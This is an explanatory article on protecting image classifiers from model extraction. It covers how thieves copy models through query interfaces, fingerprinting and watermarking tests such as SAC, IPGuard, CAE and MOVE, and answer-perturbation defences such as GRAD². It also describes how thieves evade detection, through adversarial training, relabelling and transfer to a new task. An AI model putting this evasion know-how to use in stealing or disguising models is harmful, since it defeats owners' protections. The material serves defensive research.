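# Defending models against extraction with sample correlation, embedded external features and gradient redirection

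## What is model extraction, and what can the owner of a copied model do?

Model extraction is the training of a new machine-learning model on the answers that an existing model, the victim, gives to queries. Companies sell access to models through query interfaces: a customer sends an input, such as a photograph, and receives a prediction, while the model's file stays on the company's servers. A customer who stores enough inputs and answers ends up with a labelled training set, and can use it to build a rival. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, carried out the first attacks of this kind on commercial services. On Amazon's service they copied a model for handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. (They had trained the victim themselves, in their own account.)

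*Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) proposes sample correlation (SAC), which compares how two models relate the same inputs to one another. *MOVE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) plants a harmless trait in the victim model during training and later looks for it in a suspect model. Both methods produce evidence after a theft. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) instead proposes GRAD², which slightly alters the victim's answers so that a copy learns badly from them. The experiments in all three papers used image classifiers.

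### How a thief makes a copy

A classifier assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the list has ten classes, including cat, ship and truck. Most classifiers first compute a probability for every class, and this set of probabilities is called the posterior. For example, a classifier with three classes might return 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer. This posterior shows that the picture looks somewhat like a dog, which the label "cat" alone would not. The extra information is useful to a thief copying the model.

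Training needs a number for how far a model's output lies from the desired output. This number is the loss. If *y* is the victim's posterior for an input *x*, and *f(x)* is the copy's posterior for the same input, the usual choice is the cross-entropy

H(y, f(x)) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log f(x)ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the classes. Suppose the copy returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the picture above. The loss is then about 0.887. It falls to its minimum, about 0.802, when the copy's three probabilities equal the victim's.

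A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Training moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats this with other examples. For the cross-entropy, the direction of the step is

−∇H = Σᵢ yᵢ ∇ log f(x)ᵢ.

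Each term in the sum is the change that would raise the copy's confidence in one class, weighted by the probability the victim model returned for that class. The victim's owner therefore has some influence over every step of the thief's training, which GRAD² uses.

Mazeika and colleagues study a simple form of Knockoff Nets, an extraction method from 2019. In their experiments, a thief who wants a CIFAR-10 classifier gathers 183,763 pictures from the large public collection ImageNet, chosen from categories that overlap with CIFAR-10's ten. No one has to label them for the task. The thief sends the pictures to the victim in random order, stores the posterior that comes back for each, and trains a new network on these pairs for 50 passes through the data, using standard techniques. At 50 cents per thousand queries, the minimum price that Tramèr and colleagues found at Google in 2016, the answers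 would cost about $92.

The attacker needs to know very little about the victim model. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) examines an attacker who starts from a publicly available network and has no information about the victim's architecture, its training data or even what its output classes mean. The method has hardly changed since then. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still describes the standard setting as querying the victim on an auxiliary dataset, collecting its output probabilities and training a model on them.

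An attacker can instead copy a simple model by solving equations. A logistic regression with *d* input features returns a probability *p* such that log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights *w* and constant β, so *d* + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for all of them. Deep networks do not yield equations this easy to solve. To copy them, some attackers who lack suitable pictures train a second network to generate queries. These "data-free" attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). Other attackers measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions while it runs the model. Researchers have also applied extraction to large language models, and *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026)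 compares six such attacks.

### What the thief starts with and does next

Someone with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read outputs, while someone with white-box access also has its parameters. The distinction applies to owners as well as attackers, because an owner who suspects that a rival's product is a copy may only be able to query it.

Li and colleagues classify thefts by what the thief can access. At one extreme, the thief has the victim's model file and deploys it unchanged. Another thief may have the parameters but no training data, for example because the owner published the model, and can adapt the model with other data. A third may have the training data but only query access to the model. They consider a thief with query access alone the most threatening, because nothing has to leak first. Taking the file is theft but not extraction, and a defence that acts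 on the model's answers cannot prevent it.

Some services return a probability for every class (the full posterior), while others return only the top label. Withholding the probabilities is the obvious countermeasure, and Tramèr and colleagues found that it raised the number of queries needed to copy some simple models by a factor of up to 100. The protection can be much weaker for deep networks. Wang and Luan (2026) report in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that a Knockoff Nets copy of a CIFAR-10 model reached 87.32% accuracy from full posteriors and 83.51% from top labels. The gap was wider for an attack that generates synthetic queries, which reached 75.50% from full posteriors and 62.55% from top labels.

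This protection also hurts honest customers. Mazeika and colleagues noted in 2022 that OpenAI's interface returned only 2% of the available posterior, and that the interface of AI21 Studio, another seller of language models, returned 0.03%. Customers mostly could not find out how uncertain a prediction was or what the runner-up answers were.

Once a thief has a working model, there are several ways to change it, and some of them also hide where it came from. Guan and colleagues test the following:

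- Fine-tuning continues the training for a few passes on the thief's own data, adjusting either the last layer or the whole network.
- Pruning deletes parts of the network that contribute little. In their experiments, the choice depends on how strongly each neuron activates.
- Transfer learning adapts the model to a related task, for instance from CIFAR-10 to ten of the classes in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.
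- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data. These are inputs with tiny alterations, calculated to cause a wrong prediction.

Adversarial training and transfer to a new task matter most for detection, because many earlier methods identified a copy by feeding it adversarial examples and checking whether it made the same mistakes as the victim model. Adversarial training removes many of those mistakes, and a copy transferred to a new task no longer has the old labels, so the same mistakes can't appear.

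### How good the copies are

Mazeika and colleagues measured what a thief gets when the owner does nothing to defend the model. They attacked each victim model with two sets of queries, one with the same subject matter as the victim's training data and one from different categories. CUB200, the third dataset, contains photographs of 200 bird species.

| Task | Victim's accuracy | Copy, related queries | Copy, unrelated queries |
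|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| CUB200 | 81.4% | 59.7% | 58.7% |

The CIFAR-10 copy is a serious competitor, though its error rate is 9%, against 6% for the victim. The copied bird classifier is more than 20 points less accurate than the original, so probably few customers would switch to it. The difference between attacks with related and unrelated queries is 9 points on CIFAR-100 but about one point on the other two tasks, so Mazeika and colleagues' description of related queries as far more effective holds only for CIFAR-100. The "unrelated" queries for CIFAR-10 also resembled its own images, since they came from CIFAR-100, which consists of small photographs in the same format.

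These results are from 2022 and cover small image models, and attacks have improved since. In a comparison by Wang and Luan, an attack called DualCOS produced a CIFAR-10 copy with 94.86% accuracy from a victim model with 95.54%. One older attack in the same comparison reached only 29.58% from a victim above 90%, but an owner has to plan for the best attack available.

Accuracy is one measure of a copy. Another is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the victim model agree, including those the victim gets wrong. A thief who wants to sell predictions cares about accuracy. Someone who wants to get messages past a spam filter needs a copy with high fidelity so that they can test messages on it privately first. For reasons like this, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes extraction as often "a step toward other attacks".

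Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, rate an attack by dividing the cost of building a model from independently collected data by the cost of building an equally close one from the victim's answers. An attack is worthwhile when this ratio exceeds one. On this view, a defence can succeed even if copying remains possible, as long as it makes collecting data independently the cheaper option.

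### Proving theft or spoiling the copy

An owner can try to prove a theft after it has happened, or try to make the model's answers less useful to a thief by altering them. To prove a theft, the owner needs a suspect and some way to query or inspect the suspect's model. Proof may support a legal claim, but the copy already exists by then. Altering the answers doesn't require a suspect, but the owner has to do it all the time and for every customer, because a careful thief's queries look like anyone else's.

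Methods of proof are either fingerprinting or watermarking. A fingerprint is a trait that the victim model already has, so finding one doesn't require changing how the model is trained. SAC is a fingerprinting method that uses the pattern of similarities between the victim model's outputs on pairs of inputs, and an owner can apply it to a model that has been on sale for years. A watermark is a trait that the owner must deliberately add before release. Watermarks can reduce accuracy. Guan and colleagues cite one, EWE, that lowers it by 4% on CIFAR-10.

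Many watermarks are also backdoors. The owner trains the victim to give a chosen wrong label whenever a secret pattern appears in the image, and later checks whether the suspect does the same. Li and colleagues object that anyone who discovers the pattern can use it to control the victim's predictions. MOVE is a watermark designed to avoid this. The owner repaints a few training images in a distinctive style but leaves their labels correct, so that no pattern forces a wrong answer.

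GRAD² is a perturbation defence that shifts some probability between classes in each posterior before the customer sees it, within a limit that the owner sets. Wang, Yang and Ding point out that every such method trades usefulness for protection, since returning pure noise would defeat all thieves but would also be useless to customers.

Owners can also monitor queries for suspicious patterns. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that oversensitive detectors flag honest customers, and NIST warns that well-resourced attackers can evade them.

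### How to read the test results

Tests of perturbation defences are easy to interpret because they report the copy's accuracy with and without the defence. Tests of ownership, which usually report the AUC, p-value and false positive rate, need more careful interpretation.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen stolen model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen independent one. An independent model does the same task but was not derived from the victim. Suppose two stolen models score 0.9 and 0.6, and two independent models score 0.7 and 0.2. The stolen model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and the AUC is 1 when every stolen model scores higher than every independent one.

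A false positive is an independent model that the test classifies as stolen. If the owner in this example accuses every model that scores above 0.65, the independent model at 0.7 is a false positive, and the owner misses the stolen model at 0.6. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 clears the independent model but still misses the stolen one. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so it is of limited use to an owner with a single suspect. Even an AUC of 1 shows only that some cut-off would have separated the stolen and independent models in the experiment, and the owner still has to choose one before knowing whether the suspect is stolen.

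A p-value is the probability of a result at least as striking as the observed one if the suspect were independent. Suppose there are ten pairs of images, each with a marked and a plain version, and an independent model is equally likely to be more confident on either version. If the suspect is more confident on the marked version in all ten pairs, the p-value is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. This is not the probability that the suspect is innocent, which also depends on how plausible the theft was to begin with. An owner who accuses whenever the p-value falls below 0.01 should expect about two false positives among 200 independent models. If independent models tend to be more confident on marked images for some reason other than copying, the p-value will be too small and the owner should expect more false positives.

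## How can correlations between outputs show that one model was copied from another?

Sample correlation (SAC) tests whether a suspect model groups inputs the way the victim model does. If the victim returns similar answers for two images, a copy trained on those answers usually will too. The owner sends the same images to both models, measures how similar each model's answers are for every pair of images, and compares the two sets of measurements. Older fingerprinting methods compared answers one image at a time and mostly used adversarial examples, and thieves could exploit either feature to avoid detection.

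### Why fingerprints made of adversarial examples fail

A classifier's boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes tie for the highest score. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, reasoned that separately trained networks would have different boundaries even if they were equally accurate, and they built a fingerprint from points close to the victim's boundary. To find such a point, the owner picks two classes *i* and *j*, starts with an image that the victim assigns to class *i*, and adjusts its pixels to minimise

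max(0, Zᵢ − Zⱼ + k) + max(0, maxₜ Zₜ − Zᵢ).

Here *Z* is the network's score for each class before it converts the scores into probabilities, and *t* runs over all classes except *i* and *j*. The expression reaches zero once class *j* leads class *i* by at least *k* and no third class is ahead of *i*. A small *k* keeps the point near the boundary, where even a slight change to a stolen model may flip the label, while a large *k* places it deeper inside class *j*, where independent models are more likely to return the same label.

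The owner makes 100 of these points, records the victim's label for each, and later counts how often the suspect returns the same label. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuned copies matched the victim on all 100 points, and the most heavily pruned copy matched on 71. Cao and colleagues also trained 80 independent models, including 50 with the victim's architecture and training data but different random starting parameters. None matched the victim on more than 9 points.

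Every stolen model in that test was made from the victim's own file. Cao and colleagues did not test extraction, in which a thief trains a new network on the victim's outputs, but they suggested that it might evade detection. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) confirmed that it does in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*. IPGuard's points produced the recorded label 17.6% of the time in retrained copies and 16.3% of the time in independent models, with an AUC of 0.63 for telling the two apart.

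Their own fingerprint, known as CAE after the "conferrable adversarial examples" in the title, was designed to survive extraction. The owner trains 18 surrogate models on the victim's labels, to stand in for a thief's copy, and 18 independent models on the true labels. The owner then searches for small alterations to images that cause the same wrong answer in the surrogates but not in the independent models. Each altered image gets the score

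(share of surrogates fooled) × (1 − share of independent models fooled),

and the owner keeps it if the score is at least 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, only an image that fools every surrogate and no independent model can pass, because 17/18 is already below 0.95.

CAE reached an AUC of 1.0 on retrained copies that had not been used in the search. The margin was narrower than one might infer from that score, because unseen independent models still gave the recorded wrong label more than half the time, while a random guess among ten classes would match it only 10% of the time. Lukas and colleagues think this is partly because many of the alterations change the predicted label from cat to dog or from car to truck, which are mistakes any classifier is prone to make.

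Adversarial training makes both fingerprints unreliable. In the version that Guan and colleagues use, the thief first extracts a copy from the victim's labels and then trains it for a few more passes to solve

min_θ Σₓ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} loss(f_θ(x + δ), f_victim(x)).

The inner part finds the alteration δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the copy's loss on an image *x*. The outer part adjusts the copy's parameters θ so that the copy still gives the altered image the victim's label for the original. The thief therefore needs no true labels. This training pushes the copy's decision boundary away from the images. A fingerprint image just across the victim's boundary may then lie on the near side of the copy's boundary, where the copy classifies it correctly.

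Lukas and colleagues reported a weakness in their own method. Copies that they trained adversarially from scratch gave the recorded label for only 15% of the fingerprint images, far below the 75% needed for an accusation. These copies were still about as accurate as the victim model, at 89.75% compared with 89.30%.

Both fingerprints also fail if the thief moves the copy to a task with different labels, because the recorded answers are no longer among the copy's classes. This is true however much of the victim's network the thief has kept.

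### From outputs to a similarity matrix

SAC replaces the question of whether two models return the same label with a comparison of matrices. It has four steps:

1. The owner chooses *n* inputs and records the victim's and the suspect's output for each.
2. For each model separately, the owner computes the similarity between its outputs on every pair of inputs. This gives two tables of *n* rows and *n* columns.
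3. The owner subtracts one table from the other and averages the absolute differences.
4. If the average is no greater than a threshold *d*, the owner treats the suspect as stolen.

For the second step Guan and colleagues mostly use cosine similarity. If *oᵢ* is a model's posterior for input *i*, written as a list of numbers, the entry for inputs *i* and *j* is

Cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · oⱼ) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖oⱼ‖).

The numerator multiplies the two posteriors class by class and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so identical posteriors score 1 and posteriors with no class in common score 0. Suppose a model returns 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer on one image, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on another. The similarity between these posteriors is 0.98. If a third image gets 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the similarity between its posterior and the first is 0.40.

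The alternative is a Gaussian similarity, exp(−‖oᵢ − oⱼ‖² / 2δ²), where δ is a width the owner chooses. It equals 1 for identical posteriors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Guan and colleagues compared the two versions in nine CIFAR-10 tests, and both reached an AUC of 1.0 in every test. They preferred the cosine because it left a wider gap between stolen and independent models.

With *V* for the victim's matrix and *S* for the suspect's, the distance in the third step is

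D = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ − Vᵢⱼ|.

For each model, 100 queries give a correlation matrix with 10,000 entries. Each pair of outputs appears twice and the diagonal is always 1, so only 4,950 entries are separate measurements.

### A worked example with four images

The calculation is easy to do by hand when each model returns a single label. A label then counts as a posterior with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest, and the cosine is 1 if two images receive the same label and 0 if they do not. Suppose the victim labels four images cat, cat, dog and ship. Suspect A labels them cat, cat, dog and dog, and suspect B labels them cat, dog, ship and dog. The matrices are:

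```
Victim       Suspect A    Suspect B
1 1 0 0      1 1 0 0      1 0 0 0
1 1 0 0      1 1 0 0      0 1 0 1
0 0 1 0      0 0 1 1      0 0 1 0
0 0 0 1      0 0 1 1      0 1 0 1
```

Suspect A puts the third and fourth images in the same class, but the victim does not. This changes two of the sixteen entries, so the distance is 2/16, or 0.125. Suspect B separates the first two images, which the victim puts together, and joins the second and fourth, which the victim keeps apart. This changes four entries, so the distance is 4/16, or 0.25.

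Suppose a thief steals the victim model and renames its classes, so that it labels the four images fish, fish, car and tree. The first two images still share a label, and each of the other two still has its own. The matrix is therefore identical to the victim's, and the distance between the two matrices is 0.

| Model | Labels in common with the victim | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect A | 3 of 4 | 0.125 |
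| Suspect B | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Relabelled copy | 0 of 4 | 0 |

A test that counts matching labels would rank the relabelled copy as the least suspicious of the three, even though it is the victim with its classes renamed. Relabelling doesn't affect the correlations even when they are computed from full posteriors, because reordering the classes changes neither the dot products nor the vector lengths in the cosine. The owner can also compare models with different numbers of classes, since the size of the correlation matrix depends only on the number of inputs.

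Renaming is the simplest way to disguise a copied model. A thief who moves the model to a new task also retrains some or all of its layers. This can change the grouping itself, so the distance for such a copy will usually be above zero.

### When only the top label is visible

When a service returns no probabilities, Guan and colleagues build an artificial posterior from the label:

p = (1 − ε) × (1 for the returned label, 0 for the others) + ε × (an equal share for every class).

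With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the returned label gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. This smoothed label is closer in form to a real posterior.

Smoothing does not recover the missing information. If the owner smooths both models' labels in this way, two images with the same label still have a similarity of 1, and two with different labels have a similarity of about 0.02 instead of 0. This shrinks every difference between the matrices by the same factor, so the ranking of the suspects stays the same. With labels only, SAC in effect counts the pairs of images that one model groups together and the other separates, as in the four-image example.

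### Setting the threshold

The owner still has to decide how small a distance is suspicious. In 2022 Guan and colleagues suggested setting the threshold, *d*, halfway between the average distance for independent models and the average for adversarially trained copies, so the owner has to produce some of each. They left the best choice of *d* to future work.

Two years later, Guan, Liang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler rule in *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition*. The owner obtains four independent models, measures their distances from the victim, and takes the smallest as the threshold. Any suspect at least that close counts as stolen. The owner has to use the same threshold for all suspects, because they don't know which kind of theft to expect. In facial emotion recognition, the rule gave thresholds between 0.295 and 0.321 for victims with four different architectures,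 and a threshold from one architecture also worked reasonably well for the others. Four models are a small sample for estimating how close an independent model might come to the victim.

### Which images to use

Suppose the four images in the example actually show two cats, a dog and a ship. Any competent classifier, even one built independently of the victim, would label them correctly and so have a distance of 0 from the victim. Agreement on easy inputs mostly shows that two models do the same job, so the owner needs inputs on which independent models tend to differ.

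The victim's mistakes are a good place to look. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, calculated how much they help. Let *a* be the victim's accuracy, *b* the suspect's accuracy, and *δ* the share of all inputs on which the two disagree. If they disagree on an input that the victim gets right, the suspect must be wrong, which can happen on at most 1 − *b* of inputs. At least *δ* − (1 − *b*) of inputs must therefore be disagreements on which the victim is wrong. Since the victim is wrong on 1 − *a* of inputs, the rate of disagreement among its mistakes is at least

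(δ − (1 − b)) / (1 − a).

If the victim is 90% accurate, an independent model is 95% accurate and they disagree on 12% of inputs, a random image has a 12% chance of telling them apart. An image that the victim gets wrong has at least a 70% chance. This minimum is lower when the independent model is less accurate, falling to 20% at 90% accuracy.

Guan and colleagues have proposed three ways of finding informative images, and each gives its name to a version of SAC.

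**SAC-w** uses misclassified images. The owner trains several surrogate models on the victim's outputs, then searches the owner's own training data for images that the victim and all the surrogates get wrong. The surrogates filter out mistakes that copies do not inherit. The owner can also train independent models and keep only the images that they classify correctly, since an image that every model gets wrong is not evidence of copying. Fifty misclassified images were enough to detect the thefts in the CIFAR-10 tests. However, finding them usually requires thousands of ordinary images, and preparing the fingerprint took 2,380 seconds.

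**SAC-m** makes difficult images instead of searching for them. It uses CutMix, a technique that other researchers developed for enlarging training sets, which cuts a patch out of one picture and pastes it into another:

x̃ = M ⊙ x₀ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₁.

*M* is a mask that is 1 where the pixel comes from the first picture and 0 where it comes from the second, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The owner can repeat the cut and paste several times, and on CIFAR-10 also flips the result. A picture that is part frog and part truck has no single correct label, so two independent models are less likely to give similar outputs for it, while a copy's outputs still tend to resemble the victim's. The owner needs no surrogates or true labels and can start with just 50 or 100 ordinary images.

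Guan and colleagues tested how much CutMix contributes by running SAC on 100 unaltered images. Against copies extracted from labels, the AUC was 0.88 with the unaltered images and 1.00 with CutMix. Against adversarially trained copies, it was 0.78 and 0.92. Using only the images that the victim misclassified out of 100 did no better than using unaltered images. This is a weak test of the idea behind SAC-w, because a victim with 87.3% accuracy misclassifies only about 13 images in 100, and probably fewer in its own training set.

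**SAC-JC** compresses ordinary photographs in the JPEG format. Compression discards fine detail and leaves small distortions, which are enough to make models' answers diverge. Guan and colleagues chose JPEG from 14 standard ways of degrading an image because it had the highest average AUC across their stealing attacks. Its lead may be partly luck, since the best of 14 options on one set of tests will tend to do less well on others. Compressed photographs are also common online, so a thief who screens incoming queries has little reason to notice them, while adversarial examples are easier to spot and reject. Anyone who can query both models can run the test, whereas IPGuard and CAE need the victim's parameters to calculate their images.

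More images do not always help. Godinot and colleagues found that most fingerprints stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and that SAC got worse between 100 and 400. They suspect that adding images makes all the matrices more similar, whether or not one model is a copy of the other.

### Turning yes-or-no answers into a vector

A face-verification model predicts whether two photographs show the same person. It returns no class label or posterior for either photograph, so the cosine formula has no inputs. The 2024 paper solves this by building a list of answers for each photograph.

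The owner gathers 51 photographs of one person, sets one aside as the target and compresses it as a JPEG. The owner has the model compare the target with each of the other 50, and records 1 for every "same person" and 0 for every "different person". The resulting 50-entry vector replaces the target's posterior. After repeating this for other targets, the owner computes the cosine similarity between the targets' vectors and continues with SAC as before.

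With four reference photographs instead of 50, one target might produce the vector 1, 1, 0, 1 and another 1, 0, 0, 1. Their cosine similarity is 2/(√3 × √2), or about 0.82. The compression matters because all the photographs in a set show the same person. A good model would answer "same person" for nearly every pair of clear photographs, so the vectors would be almost all ones and their similarities close to 1. The method also needs many more queries than ordinary SAC, since 25 targets require 1,250 comparisons.

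### How Guan and colleagues tested SAC

For the classification tasks, the owner trained the victim on half of the training images, and the thief used the other half to query the victim and train a copy. Each group of extracted copies or independent models had 20 members, five from each of four common architectures (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet). The AUC compares a group of copies with the group of independent models. For face verification, the owner and the thief used different public collections of faces.

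In the classification tests, the thief's images and the victim's training data were two halves of one collection, so they had the same subject matter. The results do not cover a thief who queries a CIFAR-10 model with unrelated images, as Mazeika and colleagues did in some of their attacks.

The difficulty of the test also depends on which half of the data the independent models were trained on, which the papers do not specify. In guanjiyang's *SAC_JC*, the public code for the 2024 paper, a separate script trains these models, and the instructions do not specify the data either. If the models were trained on the owner's half, they might have learned some of the same mistakes as the victim, which was trained on the same examples, and the test would be harder to pass. If they were trained on the thief's half, the test would be easier and would not show how SAC treats a competitor who happened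 to train on the owner's data.

On CIFAR-10, all the methods detected fine-tuned copies with an AUC of 1.00. The table gives the AUC for the other kinds of theft. EWE is the watermark that lowered the victim's accuracy by four points. A dash means the method cannot be applied.

| Theft | IPGuard | CAE | EWE | SAC-w | SAC-m | SAC-JC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
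| Extraction from labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extraction from posteriors | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extraction, then adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Transfer to ten CIFAR-100 classes, all layers | – | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

IPGuard and CAE perform close to chance once the thief uses adversarial training. This is a realistic option for the thief, since it lowered the stolen model's accuracy by only 2.5 to 3.8 points, depending on the architecture. SAC-m also does worse against adversarial training than against ordinary extraction, with its score falling from 1.00 to 0.92. This fall suggests that differences in correlation depend a little on how robust a model is to adversarial examples, although Guan and colleagues argue that they do not.

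In Guan and colleagues' comparison, CAE scored 0.83 on copies extracted from labels, while Lukas and colleagues had measured 1.0 on retrained copies. The difference probably comes from the set-up. Guan and colleagues mixed four architectures, and they report that the rate at which CAE's images fool a model varies widely between architectures. They were also comparing CAE with a rival method they had designed.

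The results on other data are good but less uniform. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Guan and colleagues report that SAC-m scored 0.95 against extraction from labels on both CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Against adversarially trained copies, it scored 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.89 on FashionMNIST. IPGuard and CAE scored 0.34 and 0.36 against the adversarially trained copies on FashionMNIST, which is worse than guessing, because adversarial training had made the stolen models less likely than independent ones to match the fingerprint. On Tiny-ImageNet, EWE was the best method against adversarially trained copies, scoring 1.00 compared with 0.92 for SAC-w and 0.96 for SAC-JC, but it scored only 0.48 after ordinary fine-tuning of all layers.

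Speed is one of SAC's clearest advantages. SAC-m took 4.45 seconds to prepare a fingerprint for CIFAR-10, and SAC-JC took 0.16 seconds. CAE took 25,537 seconds, or about seven hours, because it has to train dozens of networks first. The 2024 paper describes SAC-JC as 34,393 times faster than CAE, but the times in its table give a ratio of about 160,000. These times cover only the preparation of the images. An owner who has no independent models must also train a few to set the threshold, which would take far longer.

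### Results on faces

For facial emotions, the 2024 paper used KDEF, a collection of photographs of people with different expressions. Besides AUCs, the paper reports F1 scores, which measure how well the test performs at a particular threshold. F1 combines precision, the share of accused models that are stolen, with recall, the share of stolen models that the owner catches, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A perfect test has an F1 score of 1.

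SAC-JC averaged an AUC of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.91 over six kinds of theft. CAE averaged 0.84 and 0.63, and IPGuard 0.76 and 0.54. The hardest case for SAC-JC was extraction from labels, with an AUC of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.84. For fine-tuned copies, its AUC was 1.00 but its F1 was 0.95. The AUC shows that every stolen model was closer to the victim than every independent one, so the threshold was probably too high and some independent models fell under it.

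The paper also lists very small p-values, such as 0.00000015 for copies extracted from labels. They come from a test of whether the average distance for a group of stolen models differs from the average for a group of independent models, so an owner cannot use them to measure the evidence against a single suspect.

The similarity matrix and the choice of images seem to help by about the same amount. On the same data, Guan and colleagues kept CAE's adversarial images but compared similarity matrices instead of counting matching labels, and the average AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.90. Replacing the adversarial images with JPEGs raised it further, to 0.97.

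In face verification, SAC-JC averaged an AUC of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.96. Its weakest result, an AUC of 0.92, was against knowledge distillation, in which the thief trains a new network to imitate the victim. The thief had access to the victim's parameters in that test, so the result doesn't directly measure how well SAC-JC detects extraction through a query interface. Plain photographs scored only 0.56 against the same attack, which supports compressing the target.

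### Where SAC fails

The most serious failure occurs when a thief adapts a copy to a new task. Guan and colleagues transferred the CIFAR-10 victim to ten classes of CIFAR-100 by retraining either every layer or only the last one. With full posteriors, SAC detected both kinds of copy with an AUC of 1.0. With labels only, the AUC was 0.9 when just the last layer had been retrained and 0.0 when every layer had been. An AUC of 0.0 means that the stolen models were further from the victim than the independent models were, so a test based on this distance would have flagged an independent model first.

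Guan and colleagues attribute this failure to the larger changes that full retraining makes inside the network. When only labels are visible, SAC misses the fully retrained copies, which are the ones a thief would benefit from. They were 77.9% accurate on the new task, against 72.4% for independent models. SAC does detect the copies with only a new last layer, but these were 34.0% accurate and of little use. The relabelled copy in the four-image example had a distance of 0 because its layers had not changed, whereas full retraining changes them.

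SAC-w also stops working when the thief prunes more than 60% of the neurons. This is a smaller problem for the owner because, in the CIFAR-10 test, a model pruned that far was much less accurate than the independent models. On the facial-emotion data, pruning at a ratio of only 25% cut the victim's accuracy from 86.2% to 69.2%.

None of the thieves in these experiments designed an attack specifically against SAC, and Godinot and colleagues list such adaptive attacks as an open problem for fingerprints in general. They also found that a much simpler test, which counts how often the suspect repeats the victim's mistakes, did about as well as SAC on SAC's own benchmark. SAC may therefore have scored well partly because the stolen and independent models were easy to tell apart.

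## How can features planted in training reveal a stolen model?

MOVE relies on a painting style that the owner plants during training, whereas SAC relies on traits the victim model already has. *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) described an early version of MOVE that required white-box access to the suspect model, a requirement that Guan and colleagues criticised. Li and colleagues later added a version that needs only queries.

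### How a backdoor gets lost in copying

Most earlier watermarks were backdoors, and in the 2021 paper Li and colleagues tested how copying affects one. They pasted a white square into the corner of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled these images as one chosen class, and trained a victim model on the altered set. They then copied the victim by data-free distillation, in which a second network generates the thief's queries.

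| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Images with the square that get the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | 91.99% | 0.01% |
| Victim with the backdoor | 90.03% | 98.02% |
| Copy | 70.17% | 3.84% |

Even the remaining 3.84% is probably not a trace of the backdoor. The copy gets about 30% of ordinary images wrong. If its mistakes fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, about 3.3% of images would get the chosen label without any trigger. (The MOVE paper has the same figures for the copy, but a trigger rate of 100% and an accuracy of 85.49% for the victim.)

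Li and colleagues also searched each model, starting from the white square, for a single alteration that pushes any image towards the chosen class. In the victim, the search produced something close to the square, which is weak evidence because it started there. The result for the copy is more informative, because the search moved away from the square and produced a different pattern.

A likely reason for the loss is that the thief's artificial images contain no white squares. The thief therefore never records the victim model's response to one, and the copy has little chance to learn it. MOVE faces the same difficulty, because a thief who queries a model with ordinary photographs never sends it a painting.

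### Inherent and external features

Li and colleagues call a feature inherent if every example in the original training set *D* has it, and external if none does. Every image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is in shades of grey, so greyness is an inherent feature of MNIST. A cartoon style is external to CIFAR-10, which contains only natural photographs. Many features are neither, such as a blue background, which only some CIFAR-10 photographs have.

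Inherent features are risky evidence of theft because a competitor with similar data may learn them independently. Li and colleagues found that dataset inference, an earlier test that relies on such features, flagged models as stolen that were not copies. An external feature is safer evidence as long as competitors have no reason to train on it.

A white square is also external to CIFAR-10 by this definition, but it occupies only one corner, while a painted style covers the whole image.

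### Marking the victim

The owner first chooses a style image that looks unlike the training data. For photographs, Li and colleagues suggest an oil painting or a sketch. A style-transfer network then repaints a random 10% of the training images (5,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10) in the colours and textures of the style image while preserving their content. A repainted photograph of a ship still shows a ship and keeps the label "ship".

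The repainted images replace their originals, and the owner trains the victim on the mixed set in the ordinary way:

min_θ [ Σ loss(V_θ(x), y) over plain images + Σ loss(V_θ(x′), y) over restyled images ].

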